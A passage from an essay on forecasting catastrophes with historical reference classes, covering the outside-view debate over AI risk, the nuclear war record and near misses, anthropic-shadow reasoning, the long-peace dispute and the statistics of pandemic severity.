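Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that the outside view needs past cases that are nearly interchangeable, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require the cases to be so similar.

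In the later essay, Yudkowsky illustrates the requirement with students predicting when they will finish their homework. A student expects to finish eight days before the deadline. He expected to finish his last three assignments nine or ten days early, but finished them only one or two days early. We can safely predict that he will finish about a day early and ignore his reasons for thinking this time is different, because the new assignment differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Farming and self-improving AI don't come from the same barrel, so he would rather reason about causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

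The barrel test is a good one, and every class on Freitas-Groff's list fails it. But a defence of the alternative, cautious causal reasoning, is not enough to support the thesis of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares, which is strong and specific.

Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion with a single projection. He thinks inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded the forecaster's concepts are. An outside view tends to use simple features that have proved useful before, while an inside view tends to use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He suggested examining how well earlier forecasters had done with concepts such as "self-improvement". That is a fair test, but it should also be applied to "growth mode", a concept that rests on four cases.

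Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results shows what range is reasonable, and that we can see which class someone needs to reach a high or low figure. The second point is the weakest, because the spread depends on which classes he thought to include, and he admits that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". Knowing which class an estimate depends on is more useful. If two people discover that one is thinking of mammoths and the other of electricity, they can at least discuss whether AI is likely to compete with people or be used by them.

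Freitas-Groff also points out that a general theory about intelligence should apply to animals. If intelligent agents tend to seize resources whatever their goals, then newly intelligent species should have done so. Humans did and the other great apes didn't, which is weak evidence that intelligence becomes dangerous only above some level. So a reference class too poor to give a trustworthy probability can still be used to test an argument.

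### Features that should decide the class

A shared feature is a useful basis for comparison if it affects the outcome, and the historical record sometimes shows whether it does. Freitas-Groff finds the same regional pattern as Steinhardt: 62–80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Sudden arrival therefore seems to matter. This gives someone who expects AI to become dominant within months some reason to use Australia as the comparison, and someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow adoption some reason to use Africa. Both comparisons leave out the fact that people design AI, whereas the megafauna had no influence over what humans wanted.

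For nuclear war, the possibility of retaliation is a good candidate for the feature that makes past cases comparable. No country has launched a nuclear attack in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, a period in which any attack could have brought a nuclear reply. But nuclear powers have also fought many wars against countries without the bomb, including in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and didn't use nuclear weapons in those either. Fear of direct retaliation therefore can't fully explain the restraint, and a class defined by retaliation alone would leave out whatever else contributed to it. For pandemics, the features that matter most are whether the agent spreads between people and whether anyone designed it to kill.

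In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt also compares cases with the historical record to find out what is really new about them. A forecaster can guard against choosing the answer first by writing down the relevant features before she looks up any rates. Kahneman, quoted in *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), recommends using several reference classes, and he thought the Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would give the same advice. If the classes give similar rates, the estimate is probably about right. If the rates differ, as they do for AI by a factor of more than a thousand, the forecaster needs to think harder.

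Narayanan and Kapoor complain that we can't learn from animal extinctions or industrial accidents whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. That is a good objection to using one class of past cases for the whole forecast, but if we break the forecast into parts, a class may still fit one of them. The history of electricity is relevant to how quickly organisations will hand over important work to AI, and the extinction of the megafauna is relevant to what could happen after people had lost control.

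New drugs are a better comparison than either for estimating the chance that testing misses a serious fault, because regulators require extensive trials before approving them. Freitas-Groff cites a study of drugs approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010, in which 32% later had a safety problem and 1.35% left the market because of one. The forecaster still has to decide whether a dangerous flaw in an AI system is more like a problem that requires a new warning label or one that gets a drug withdrawn, and the choice changes her estimate by a factor of about 24. But she is now choosing between two rates for a single step, and evidence about how AI systems fail after testing could help her decide.

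## What eighty years without nuclear war show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. People who consider nuclear war a tail risk often cite this record, which gives their view limited support. We can measure that support by calculating how likely eighty years without nuclear war would be at different annual probabilities of one.

| Annual hazard | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war |
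|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against the highest figures. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the average hazard at just under 4% a year. The record is much weaker evidence for distinguishing between hazards below that limit. Eighty years without nuclear war are 92% likely if the hazard is 0.1% a year and 45% likely if it is 1%, so the record favours the lower hazard by only about two to one. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 67%, while someone who first favoured 1% by nine to one should still be 81% sure of it.

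Nuclear war within a century is a tail risk at the lower hazard and the expected outcome at the higher one. Eighty years without nuclear war are too few to settle which hazard is right. It would take about 330 such years to favour the lower one by twenty to one. Even then, the record would show only the average past hazard, which may be a poor guide if the danger has recently grown.

### How close the near misses came

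Because the absence of war is such weak evidence about the risk, analysts also study *near misses*, incidents that could have led to nuclear war. They often cite three false alarms. In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack because a training programme had got into the live warning system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Yeltsin, who did not order a launch.

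Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament listed such incidents and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. Suppose there were ten, each with a 5% chance of war. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so survival would be unsurprising even though the danger was real. Spread over eighty years, the ten incidents amount to a risk of war of about 0.6% a year. The chance of getting through all ten rises to 90% if each had a 1% chance of war, and falls to 11% if each had a 20% chance.

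Finding more past near misses raises the estimated risk of nuclear war only slightly, because each one that ended peacefully is also evidence that such incidents usually do. After ten peaceful incidents, Laplace's prior gives a one in twelve chance of war in the next. With one incident every eight years, that is about 1.0% a year. If historians discovered ten more, the incidents would turn out to be twice as frequent, but the chance of war in each would fall to one in 22, making the risk about 1.1% a year. The number of incidents therefore matters less than the details of how each one ended.

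The political scientist Scott Sagan found those details alarming. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he argued that complicated organisations working under time pressure will sometimes fail in ways nobody planned for, and that adding safeguards can create new ways to fail. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

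The opposing reading is that the safeguards worked. American figures for 1977 to 1983, cited in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), support it. Operators held 999 first-stage conferences about possible missile attacks in that period. Six alarms went on to the second stage, which normally requires confirmation from a different kind of sensor, and none reached the third, where the president decides whether to launch. If several more checks would have had to fail before anyone launched, an alarming incident may have carried a very small chance of war.

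These figures are reassuring about calm periods, but the checks are weaker in a crisis. NORAD needed positive signs from two of three sources: satellites, radar, and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Once intelligence suggested an attack was likely, a false alarm from one sensor could meet that requirement. In a crisis, NORAD would even have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. Sagan's reading is therefore more persuasive for crises, and the optimistic one for calm periods.

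The risk of nuclear use in any single incident remains very hard to estimate. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022, which gave a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew that November. If the chance that they would be surrounded was one in ten, the risk of nuclear use by this route was 5%, and if it was one in a hundred, the risk was 0.5%. The paper also describes eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

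### A fault tree for war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues tried to replace such overall guesses with a model of how a false alarm between the United States and Russia could lead to war. They studied inadvertent war, in which one side wrongly concludes it is under attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. The model excludes deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches.

They used a *fault tree*, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Like Hellman, the team multiplied the rate of the first event on each route by the probabilities of the later steps, then added up the rates for all the routes. For example, a second-stage alarm causes a war only if officers pass it up to the national leader and the leader decides to launch. In a crisis, a first-stage alarm is enough if operators cannot explain it in time. The model also includes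 the possibility that one side mistakes an act of nuclear terrorism for an attack by the other.

The alarm rates come from the figures for 1977 to 1983. The rate of crises comes from Hellman, with 2% a year as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. Each crisis is assumed to last between 13 and 30 days. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, the team ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

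| Assumption about calm periods | Mean yearly risk | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Leaders would never launch on a false alarm | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The first row is the base case, and its median is the 0.9% that Rodriguez used in her average. About half of its mean risk comes from crises, which take up less than 0.2% of the time in the model, so a day of crisis is roughly 600 times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

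The leader's decision is the step with the least evidence. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case, the Norwegian rocket, in which a leader explicitly considered launching in response to a false alarm. For steps that have never failed, they used Laplace's prior, which after one peaceful case gives a one in three chance of a launch in the next. That seems far too high for a decision to start a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but point out that the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. NORAD stopped publishing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so outsiders can't check whether the old figures still hold.

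The historical record is a weak test of the model. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent war, from 1975 to 2012, would justify rejecting estimates above 8% a year. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%, which casts some doubt on the top of the base-case range but not on its mean or median.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might leave a leader almost no time to decide, while one launched from another continent would allow up to half an hour. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's shores, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each secretly took its forces off alert half the time, the risk would fall to about 0.5%.

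### Whether survivors can trust their own record

All of this treats survival as evidence, but some researchers think it is misleading. However dangerous the world is, people will never find human extinction in their own past, because nobody would be alive to look. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this *survivorship effect* makes people underestimate the risk of extreme natural disasters.

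Their main example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves survivors only one time in ten. Imagine a thousand planets like ours:

1. On 500 planets there is no eruption, and everyone survives.
2. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.
3. People are now alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9%, have an eruption in their past.

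The survivors would see a frequency of 9%, but the true probability would be 50%, about 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as the disaster becomes deadlier. For an event that always kills everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in any probability based on the historical record.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence that survival provides. The example assumes a probability of 50%, but the survivors do not know the probability and have to work it out. Suppose they know that their planet has had one eruption in eleven periods, and they are comparing a probability of 50% per period with one of 1 in 11.

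- On a planet where the probability is 50%, people have only a 0.14% chance of surviving all eleven periods. Where it is 1 in 11, they have a 39% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower probability by about 280 to 1.
- Among planets with survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is more common where the true probability is 50%. This favours the higher probability by about 4 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower probability by about 72 to 1.

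A coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses would give exactly the same 72 to 1 in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over an even chance. The equality is no accident. If an eruption has probability P and people survive each one with probability Q, the chance of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The first two factors are the same as for a coin. The last, Q^k, does not depend on P, so it does not favour one value of P over another. Ćirković and colleagues include the same factor in their formula for a series of disasters, so it is hard to see how they could reject Thomas's conclusion when Q is known. Thomas thinks they focused on the 4 to 1 and neglected the 280 to 1.

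Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened there. She can use the record of eruptions like any other data. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about the eruptions and differs only in knowing that he is Jack rather than Jill. That difference is not evidence about volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate as she does.

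The rebuttal depends on the assumption that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. But rejecting the assumption has the awkward consequence that ordinary reasoning about a coin toss would depend on whether the toss changed the size of the population.

Survivorship bias arises when an investigator selects cases *because* they survived. Someone who studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. Someone who picks ten young people on the diet at random and finds that all of them reach 100 learns a great deal. A historian who studied only nuclear crises that ended peacefully and concluded that crises are safe would be misled by survivorship bias.

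Whether the survivorship argument is right matters a lot for estimates of natural extinction risk. Thomas discusses a 2019 calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, in which humanity's 200,000 years of survival are about a million times more likely if the yearly chance of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. The survivorship argument would make this evidence worthless in the extreme case where nobody could have studied the record until now.

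Survivorship can hardly matter for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to record them. Suppose the risk of nuclear war over eighty years was 55%, and a war had a nine in ten chance of leaving survivors to record it. Even on the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, an estimate based on the record would be too low by a factor of only 1.05. History is so uninformative about superintelligent AI and engineered pandemics because humanity has not yet lived with superintelligence and has had the means to engineer a pandemic for only a short time, not because of survivorship.

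### The dispute over the long peace

The nuclear record is part of a broader debate about whether large wars have become rarer. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence have declined, citing the "long peace" between the major powers since 1945. If he is right about war, estimates based on the more violent past exaggerate the danger.

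In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the long peace is unusual enough to show a change. He used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". There were 19 large wars up to 1939, about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen years.

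Wars vary so much in size that long quiet periods can occur by chance. Clauset illustrates this variation by imagining that Americans had the same average height as now, but that their heights followed a heavy-tailed distribution like that of war deaths. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass a great many tiny ones before meeting a giant, but this would not show that giants had died out.

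Clauset simulated histories in which the sizes of wars followed the same pattern throughout, and 62% of them included a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), his original study found that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Clauset said in Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* that a richer model, with information about who fought and why, might reduce the number of years needed.

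The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch *somewhere* in the 181 years. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons changed the world has a reason to single out the years since the 1940s. If large wars had continued at random at the 1823 to 1939 rate, we would expect about ten in those 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 5%. At the average rate for the whole period, that chance would be about 15%. These results are suggestive but not conclusive, and starting the count just after the world wars began favours finding a quiet period.

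Statisticians at the University of Oslo, who are more sympathetic to Pinker, describe Clauset's result as a failure to reject the hypothesis of no change, which is different from showing that nothing changed. Clauset agrees that he cannot rule out a change, but he thinks the data rule out a dramatic one.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb criticise Pinker more harshly. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they argue that the average death toll in the historical record is far below the true average, because the true average depends heavily on enormous wars that are too rare to appear in most samples. This is a good reason not to be reassured by a few quiet decades. They also find no trend in the gaps between very large wars. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* goes further and denies that there is any scientific basis for claims that the risk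 has changed. That is too strong if it means peace is no evidence at all, because a long peace is at least somewhat more likely if the risk has fallen.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Pinker's case relies partly on war deaths as a share of the population. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always creates an apparent decline, even if wars are as frequent and as large as ever. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds no evidence of a decline in the raw sizes of wars from 1816 to 2007. The share of the population is the right measure of a person's risk of dying in a war, but raw numbers may be better for judging whether governments have become less likely to start one. The economist Michael Spagat says much of Pinker's book would stand even if its claim about war were wrong, because it covers many other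 kinds of violence.

Small wars can escalate, which is another reason not to take comfort from a run of them. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examined how deaths changed from year to year within conflicts between 1946 and 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier the next year as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they had become very large, but wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation.

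If the pattern of the past two centuries has not changed, Clauset's model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a hundred years, or roughly 0.6% a year. The model does not account for nuclear weapons, which may have made such a war less likely. But a war on that scale today would probably involve nuclear powers, and the wars in his data offer almost no precedent for the decisions that would determine whether it stayed conventional.

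## How the severity threshold turns expected pandemics into tail events

Epidemics vary in size as widely as wars do, so a forecast of the next pandemic depends heavily on how deadly it must be to count. *One Health in the public mind*, a paper on public attitudes to diseases that come from animals, calls the next pandemic a question of when rather than if. Someone can agree and still think a civilisation-ending pandemic is very unlikely.

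The word "pandemic" refers to how widely a disease spreads, with no minimum number of deaths. Five pandemics have begun in a little over a century, four of influenza (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and then COVID-19 (2019). At that rate, another is more likely than not within about 15 years. The 1918 pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people. The 2009 pandemic killed far fewer than seasonal flu does in an ordinary year, according to the University of Leeds report *Closing the Deal* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026). None of the five came close to killing a tenth of humanity.

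### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) estimated how quickly the probability falls as the threshold rises. They compiled a record of epidemics since 1600 and measured the *intensity* of each one, the number of deaths per year per thousand people in the world. They put the 1918 flu at 32 million deaths over three years, which gives an intensity of 5.7. A fast epidemic scores higher than a slow one with the same death toll, so HIV, which has killed tens of millions over several decades, would rank well below the 1918 flu.

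Their method separates how bad epidemics are from how often they happen. To estimate severity, they used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments cut many of them short. The intensities closely follow a single heavy-tailed curve. In the upper part of the curve, an epidemic ten times as intense as another is about a fifth as likely.

The number of epidemics per year has varied ninefold since 1600, so the estimated chance of an intense one depends on the period. Around 1918, when epidemics were common, an epidemic at least as intense as that year's flu had about a one in 181 chance of occurring in any year. At the rate for 2000 to 2019, the chance is one in 877.

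The weak point is the assumption that the severity curve has kept its shape. Von Agris and colleagues object that a curve fitted to data from before 1945 describes a world without antibiotics. Many victims of the 1918 flu died of bacterial infections that doctors can now treat, so the same virus would probably kill fewer people today. The low recent frequency reflects some of this progress, but perhaps not all.

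### From a threshold to a probability

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, set out a simple form of the calculation. For a pandemic at least as intense as COVID-19, it goes like this:

1. COVID-19 killed about 3.5 million people in its first 72 weeks by the official count, or about 2.5 million a year. In a world of 7.7 billion people, that is an intensity of 0.33.
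2. About 62% of the epidemics on record had an intensity below 0.001, too low to measure reliably. The other 38% were larger.
3. Among those larger epidemics, the fitted curve gives the share that reach 0.33 as (1 + 1.40 × (0.33 − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40), or about 7.0%. The values 1.40 and 0.0113 come from fitting the curve to the historical record.
4. So 38% × 7.0%, or about 2.6% of all epidemics, are at least as intense as COVID-19.
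5. Seven of the twenty years from 2000 to 2019 had an epidemic, a rate of 0.35 a year. Multiplying 0.35 by 2.6% gives about 0.9% a year, or one in 108.

Glennerster and colleagues get one in 105 with slightly different inputs, and the fuller method of Marani and colleagues gives one in 129.

A higher threshold changes only the intensity in the first step. Several forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity over five years. A pandemic would need an average intensity of 20 to kill that many people in that time. The formula gives this a probability of about 0.05% a year, or 5% over a century. If the same number of people had to die within one year, the risk over a century would be 1.6%. A global catastrophe is therefore a tail event under the same model that makes a COVID-like pandemic more likely than not within a century.

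Marani and colleagues give a 95% range of 120 to 140 years for the average wait between COVID-like events, which is far too narrow to reflect the full uncertainty. The range accounts for errors of up to 50% in the historical data, but not for chance in the recent frequency of epidemics. A count of seven epidemics in twenty years is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about three to fourteen per twenty years. That uncertainty alone could more than halve or double the estimated wait.

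### How 2% a year and 38% a lifetime came to describe the same event

This research is best known for two other figures, which contradict each other. Duke University's press release, by Michael Penn, put the chance of a pandemic with an impact similar to COVID-19 at about 2% a year. The paper's summary put the chance of experiencing one in a lifetime at about 38%, but a 2% annual risk implies an 87% chance of at least one over a hundred years.

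The 2% and 38% figures refer to pandemics of different severity. In the original version of the paper, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 59 years, or 1.7% a year, which rounds to 2%. They also considered COVID-19 without lockdowns, contact tracing and other measures, which modelling suggested could have caused up to eight times as many deaths in some countries. A pandemic of that intensity would occur about once in 209 years, which gives a 38% chance of at least one in a hundred years. The summary described this much worse event as "similar to COVID-19".

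The press release also changed the period, giving 38% as the chance that someone born in 2000 would have experienced such a pandemic "by now". The mistake is easy to miss because a risk of 2% a year gives a similar figure, 35%, over the 21 years to 2021.

Both figures are out of date. The journal's *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) more than doubled every average wait, although the corrected paper's summary still has the old 38%.

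| Threshold | Intensity | Average wait, 2021 | Average wait, corrected | Corrected risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 129 years | 54% |
| Eight times as intense | 2.63 | 209 years | 523 years | 17% |
| The 1918 flu | 5.7 | 400 years | 877 years | 11% |

The corrected yearly probabilities are about 0.8% for a pandemic like COVID-19 and 0.11% for one like the 1918 flu. A repeat of COVID-19 is still the expected outcome over a long lifetime, since the cumulative risk passes 50% after about 90 years, but a repeat of the 1918 flu is not.

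Even "like 1918" is an imprecise threshold, because historians disagree about how many people that flu killed. Glennerster and colleagues also consider an estimate of 100 million deaths, which would raise its intensity from 5.7 to 17.8. With the simple formula, that change lowers the yearly probability from about one in 800 to one in 1,800.

### What a heavy tail implies

When a distribution has a heavy tail, a few enormous events account for much of the total harm. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least a thousand people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths, and without it the mean would be about 3 million.

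Averages from a quiet period can therefore be very misleading. Von Agris and colleagues report that acute epidemics killed about 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, after adjusting for population growth. They contrast this with the company Ginkgo Bioworks' estimate, produced for the Center for Global Development, of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics. They say the higher figure depends almost entirely on disasters such as medieval plague, which antibiotics have made much less dangerous.

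The objection is fair, but the lower figure has the opposite fault. Fifty years at 19,000 deaths a year is fewer than a million, so the total cannot include the influenza pandemic of 1968–69, which killed more than a million people. The period it covers also ends just before COVID-19. The 7.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths alone, averaged over a century, come to 75,000 a year, about four times the Leeds figure.

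Cirillo and Taleb found a tail so heavy that, taken literally, the average epidemic would kill an infinite number of people. The recorded average would never settle, because a larger epidemic would eventually raise it again. Since a disease can't kill more people than there are, they refitted the curve with the world's population as an upper limit, which makes the average finite. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, it came to 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. If they are right, the historical record understates the average for epidemics, as they had already argued for wars.

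### Where extrapolation fails

The population limit caps the death toll, but it doesn't show how likely the tolls below that cap are. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal curve fits them about as well. Its tail is still heavy, but it thins faster as the death toll grows. If we extend his two fitted curves, they differ by a factor of about three at the size of the Black Death and by more than twenty at 7.7 billion deaths.

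Corral also calculated the expected total death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The historical average for such epidemics is about 21 million. The lognormal curve gives 109 million, and the type of curve Cirillo and Taleb used gives infinity if it has no upper limit, so the estimate depends more on the choice of curve than on the data.

The data also have large gaps. The list has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and Corral names ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that it omits. He concludes that the record cannot give the probability of an epidemic deadlier than the Black Death.

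Some extrapolations go much further. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reports that the researchers calculated that a pandemic capable of eliminating all human life is likely within 12,000 years, but left this out of their paper. A 2021 conference abstract by Marani, Katul and colleagues makes a more limited claim, about a pandemic that kills *most* of the global population. The two thresholds are very different, because a pandemic that killed 60% of humanity would meet the second and still leave more than three billion survivors. The abstract also predates the correction, which would probably make the wait considerably longer.

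The true probability likely falls faster than the curve near extinction because, as Steinhardt described, a deadly disease runs out of hosts and people can isolate themselves. The historical curve contains little information about these limits because no epidemic since 1600 has been severe enough to reach them.

People's responses may help explain why the tail is heavy. Corral describes a simple model in which a large epidemic frightens people into taking precautions until each case infects only about one other person. Chance then largely determines whether the outbreak dies out or continues for a long time, so final sizes vary enormously. If this is roughly right, the tail depends on how people behave as well as on the germ.

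Glennerster and colleagues cut the curve off at an intensity of 17.8, the highest credible figure for 1918. They accept that the curve must become less accurate as it approaches extinction. The cut-off is a cautious choice for deciding whether vaccine factories are worth their cost, because it keeps speculative disasters from dominating the result. It would be a mistake in a forecast, since it gives any more intense pandemic a probability of zero.

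### More outbreaks or better detection

Many health agencies think outbreaks are becoming more common. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up, concluded in 2026 that they are becoming more frequent and more severe. WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015, according to The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics* (2026). The board blames climate change, travel, the growth of cities and farming practices, among other things.

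*Historical trends demonstrate a pattern of increasingly frequent and severe spillover events* (Meadows, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) counted outbreaks of selected dangerous viruses that had passed from animals to people. Between 1963 and 2019, the number of outbreaks grew by about 5% a year and the number of deaths by nearly 9%. Growth of 5% a year would mean about fifteen times as many outbreaks in 2019 as in 1963.

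The main critics belong to REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that has disputed the case for urgent pandemic spending since publishing *Rational Policy over Panic* in 2024. They argue that much of the increase comes from better detection. Doctors in the 1960s had no genetic tests for viruses, and many poor regions had hardly any laboratories. A disease such as SARS or MERS, which each killed fewer than a thousand people, would probably have been mistaken for another illness. Von Agris and colleagues point to maps showing more outbreaks in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa in 1980, which makes little sense unless laboratories were detecting a much larger share of the North American ones.

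They also note that of the 17,232 deaths in the outbreaks Meadows and colleagues studied, Ebola and Marburg viruses caused 15,771, mostly in the West African epidemic of 2014–15. A trend that depends so heavily on one epidemic is weak evidence, for the same reason that a quiet half-century is.

Some of the evidence for a rise has also changed meaning as researchers cited one another. Bell, von Agris and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, traced a claim that two new viruses a year had spilled over into humans for a century. The claim's source had counted the viruses that scientists *discovered*, many of which may have been infecting people long before.

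Both sides cite the same 2008 study of emerging diseases. Marani and colleagues cite it for an increase in disease emergence between 1940 and 2000, and they calculate that tripling the frequency of new epidemics would cut the average wait for a pandemic as severe as 1918's from 877 years to 292. Bell and colleagues cite it for a peak in the 1980s, which the study linked to HIV, followed by a decline. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a rise over sixty years can include a peak and a decline. But because the rate had already begun to fall, the study is a poor reason to expect it to triple.

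The REPPARE researchers have an interest in the dispute because the Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed COVID-19 lockdowns, funds their project, according to the University of Leeds' *Re-Evaluating the Pandemic Preparedness And REsponse agenda (REPPARE)*. Their point about detection is still convincing, because anyone can check when the tests came into use. It shows that outbreak counts cannot establish how much the danger has grown, but it doesn't show that the danger is constant. Better detection can also hide a real increase in severity if it helps officials stop outbreaks early.

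Even a real increase in small outbreaks need not bring a matching increase in pandemics. *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* (Yuksel and Mideo, 2026) discusses a study that challenges the idea that the pathogens that infect people most often are the most likely to start spreading among them. A virus that has infected people hundreds of times without becoming established may be bad at spreading between them.

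Better detection hardly changes the count of the largest pandemics, since nobody could overlook a disease that kills millions, but it can inflate their estimated probability. In Marani and colleagues' model, doubling the number of epidemics roughly doubles the chance of a pandemic above any high severity threshold, because the distribution of severity stays the same. If the extra epidemics are only small ones that people used to miss, the true chance of a pandemic as severe as 1918's hasn't changed.

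### Engineered pathogens

The historical curve describes natural diseases, and an engineered pathogen could depart from it in both frequency and severity. The frequency of natural epidemics depends on factors such as contact between people and animals. The frequency of engineered ones would depend on how many people could make or release a dangerous pathogen, how careful they were and whether any of them wanted to cause harm. Some forecasters expect AI to increase the number of people with this ability.

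Severity could change too, since someone designing a pathogen to kill might make it deadlier and try to defeat the measures that usually control epidemics. Isolated people would still be hard to reach, but a curve fitted to natural epidemics can't show how much protection that would give.

Engineered pandemics matter most at high severity thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that engineered pandemics at least as intense as COVID-19 have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that half of them would kill a tenth of humanity. They would raise the yearly risk of a COVID-like pandemic only from about 0.8% to 0.9%, but they would double the risk of losing a tenth of humanity, from 0.05% to 0.1% a year. An estimate based only on natural epidemics would therefore include nearly all the risk of a COVID-like pandemic but miss half the risk of one that kills a tenth of humanity.

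An expert panel advising the G20 governments warned in 2025 of "the increasing likelihood of both accidental and deliberate threats". Von Agris and colleagues, who doubt much of the panel's evidence on natural outbreaks, point out that WHO and its partners still put more effort into watching for natural viruses than into making laboratories safer. The origin of COVID-19 is disputed, so researchers can't be sure that the worst pandemic of the past hundred years belongs on the curve for natural outbreaks.

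### Nuclear winter

The probability of a nuclear catastrophe, like that of an AI catastrophe, varies greatly with the severity threshold. Extending the yearly risks from the 2008 survey that Rodriguez cites over a century gives a 32% chance of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, an 11% chance of one that kills at least a billion, and a 1% chance of one that causes human extinction.

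Whether a nuclear war would kill a million people or a billion depends largely on *nuclear winter*. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, cooling the land and ruining harvests far from the fighting.

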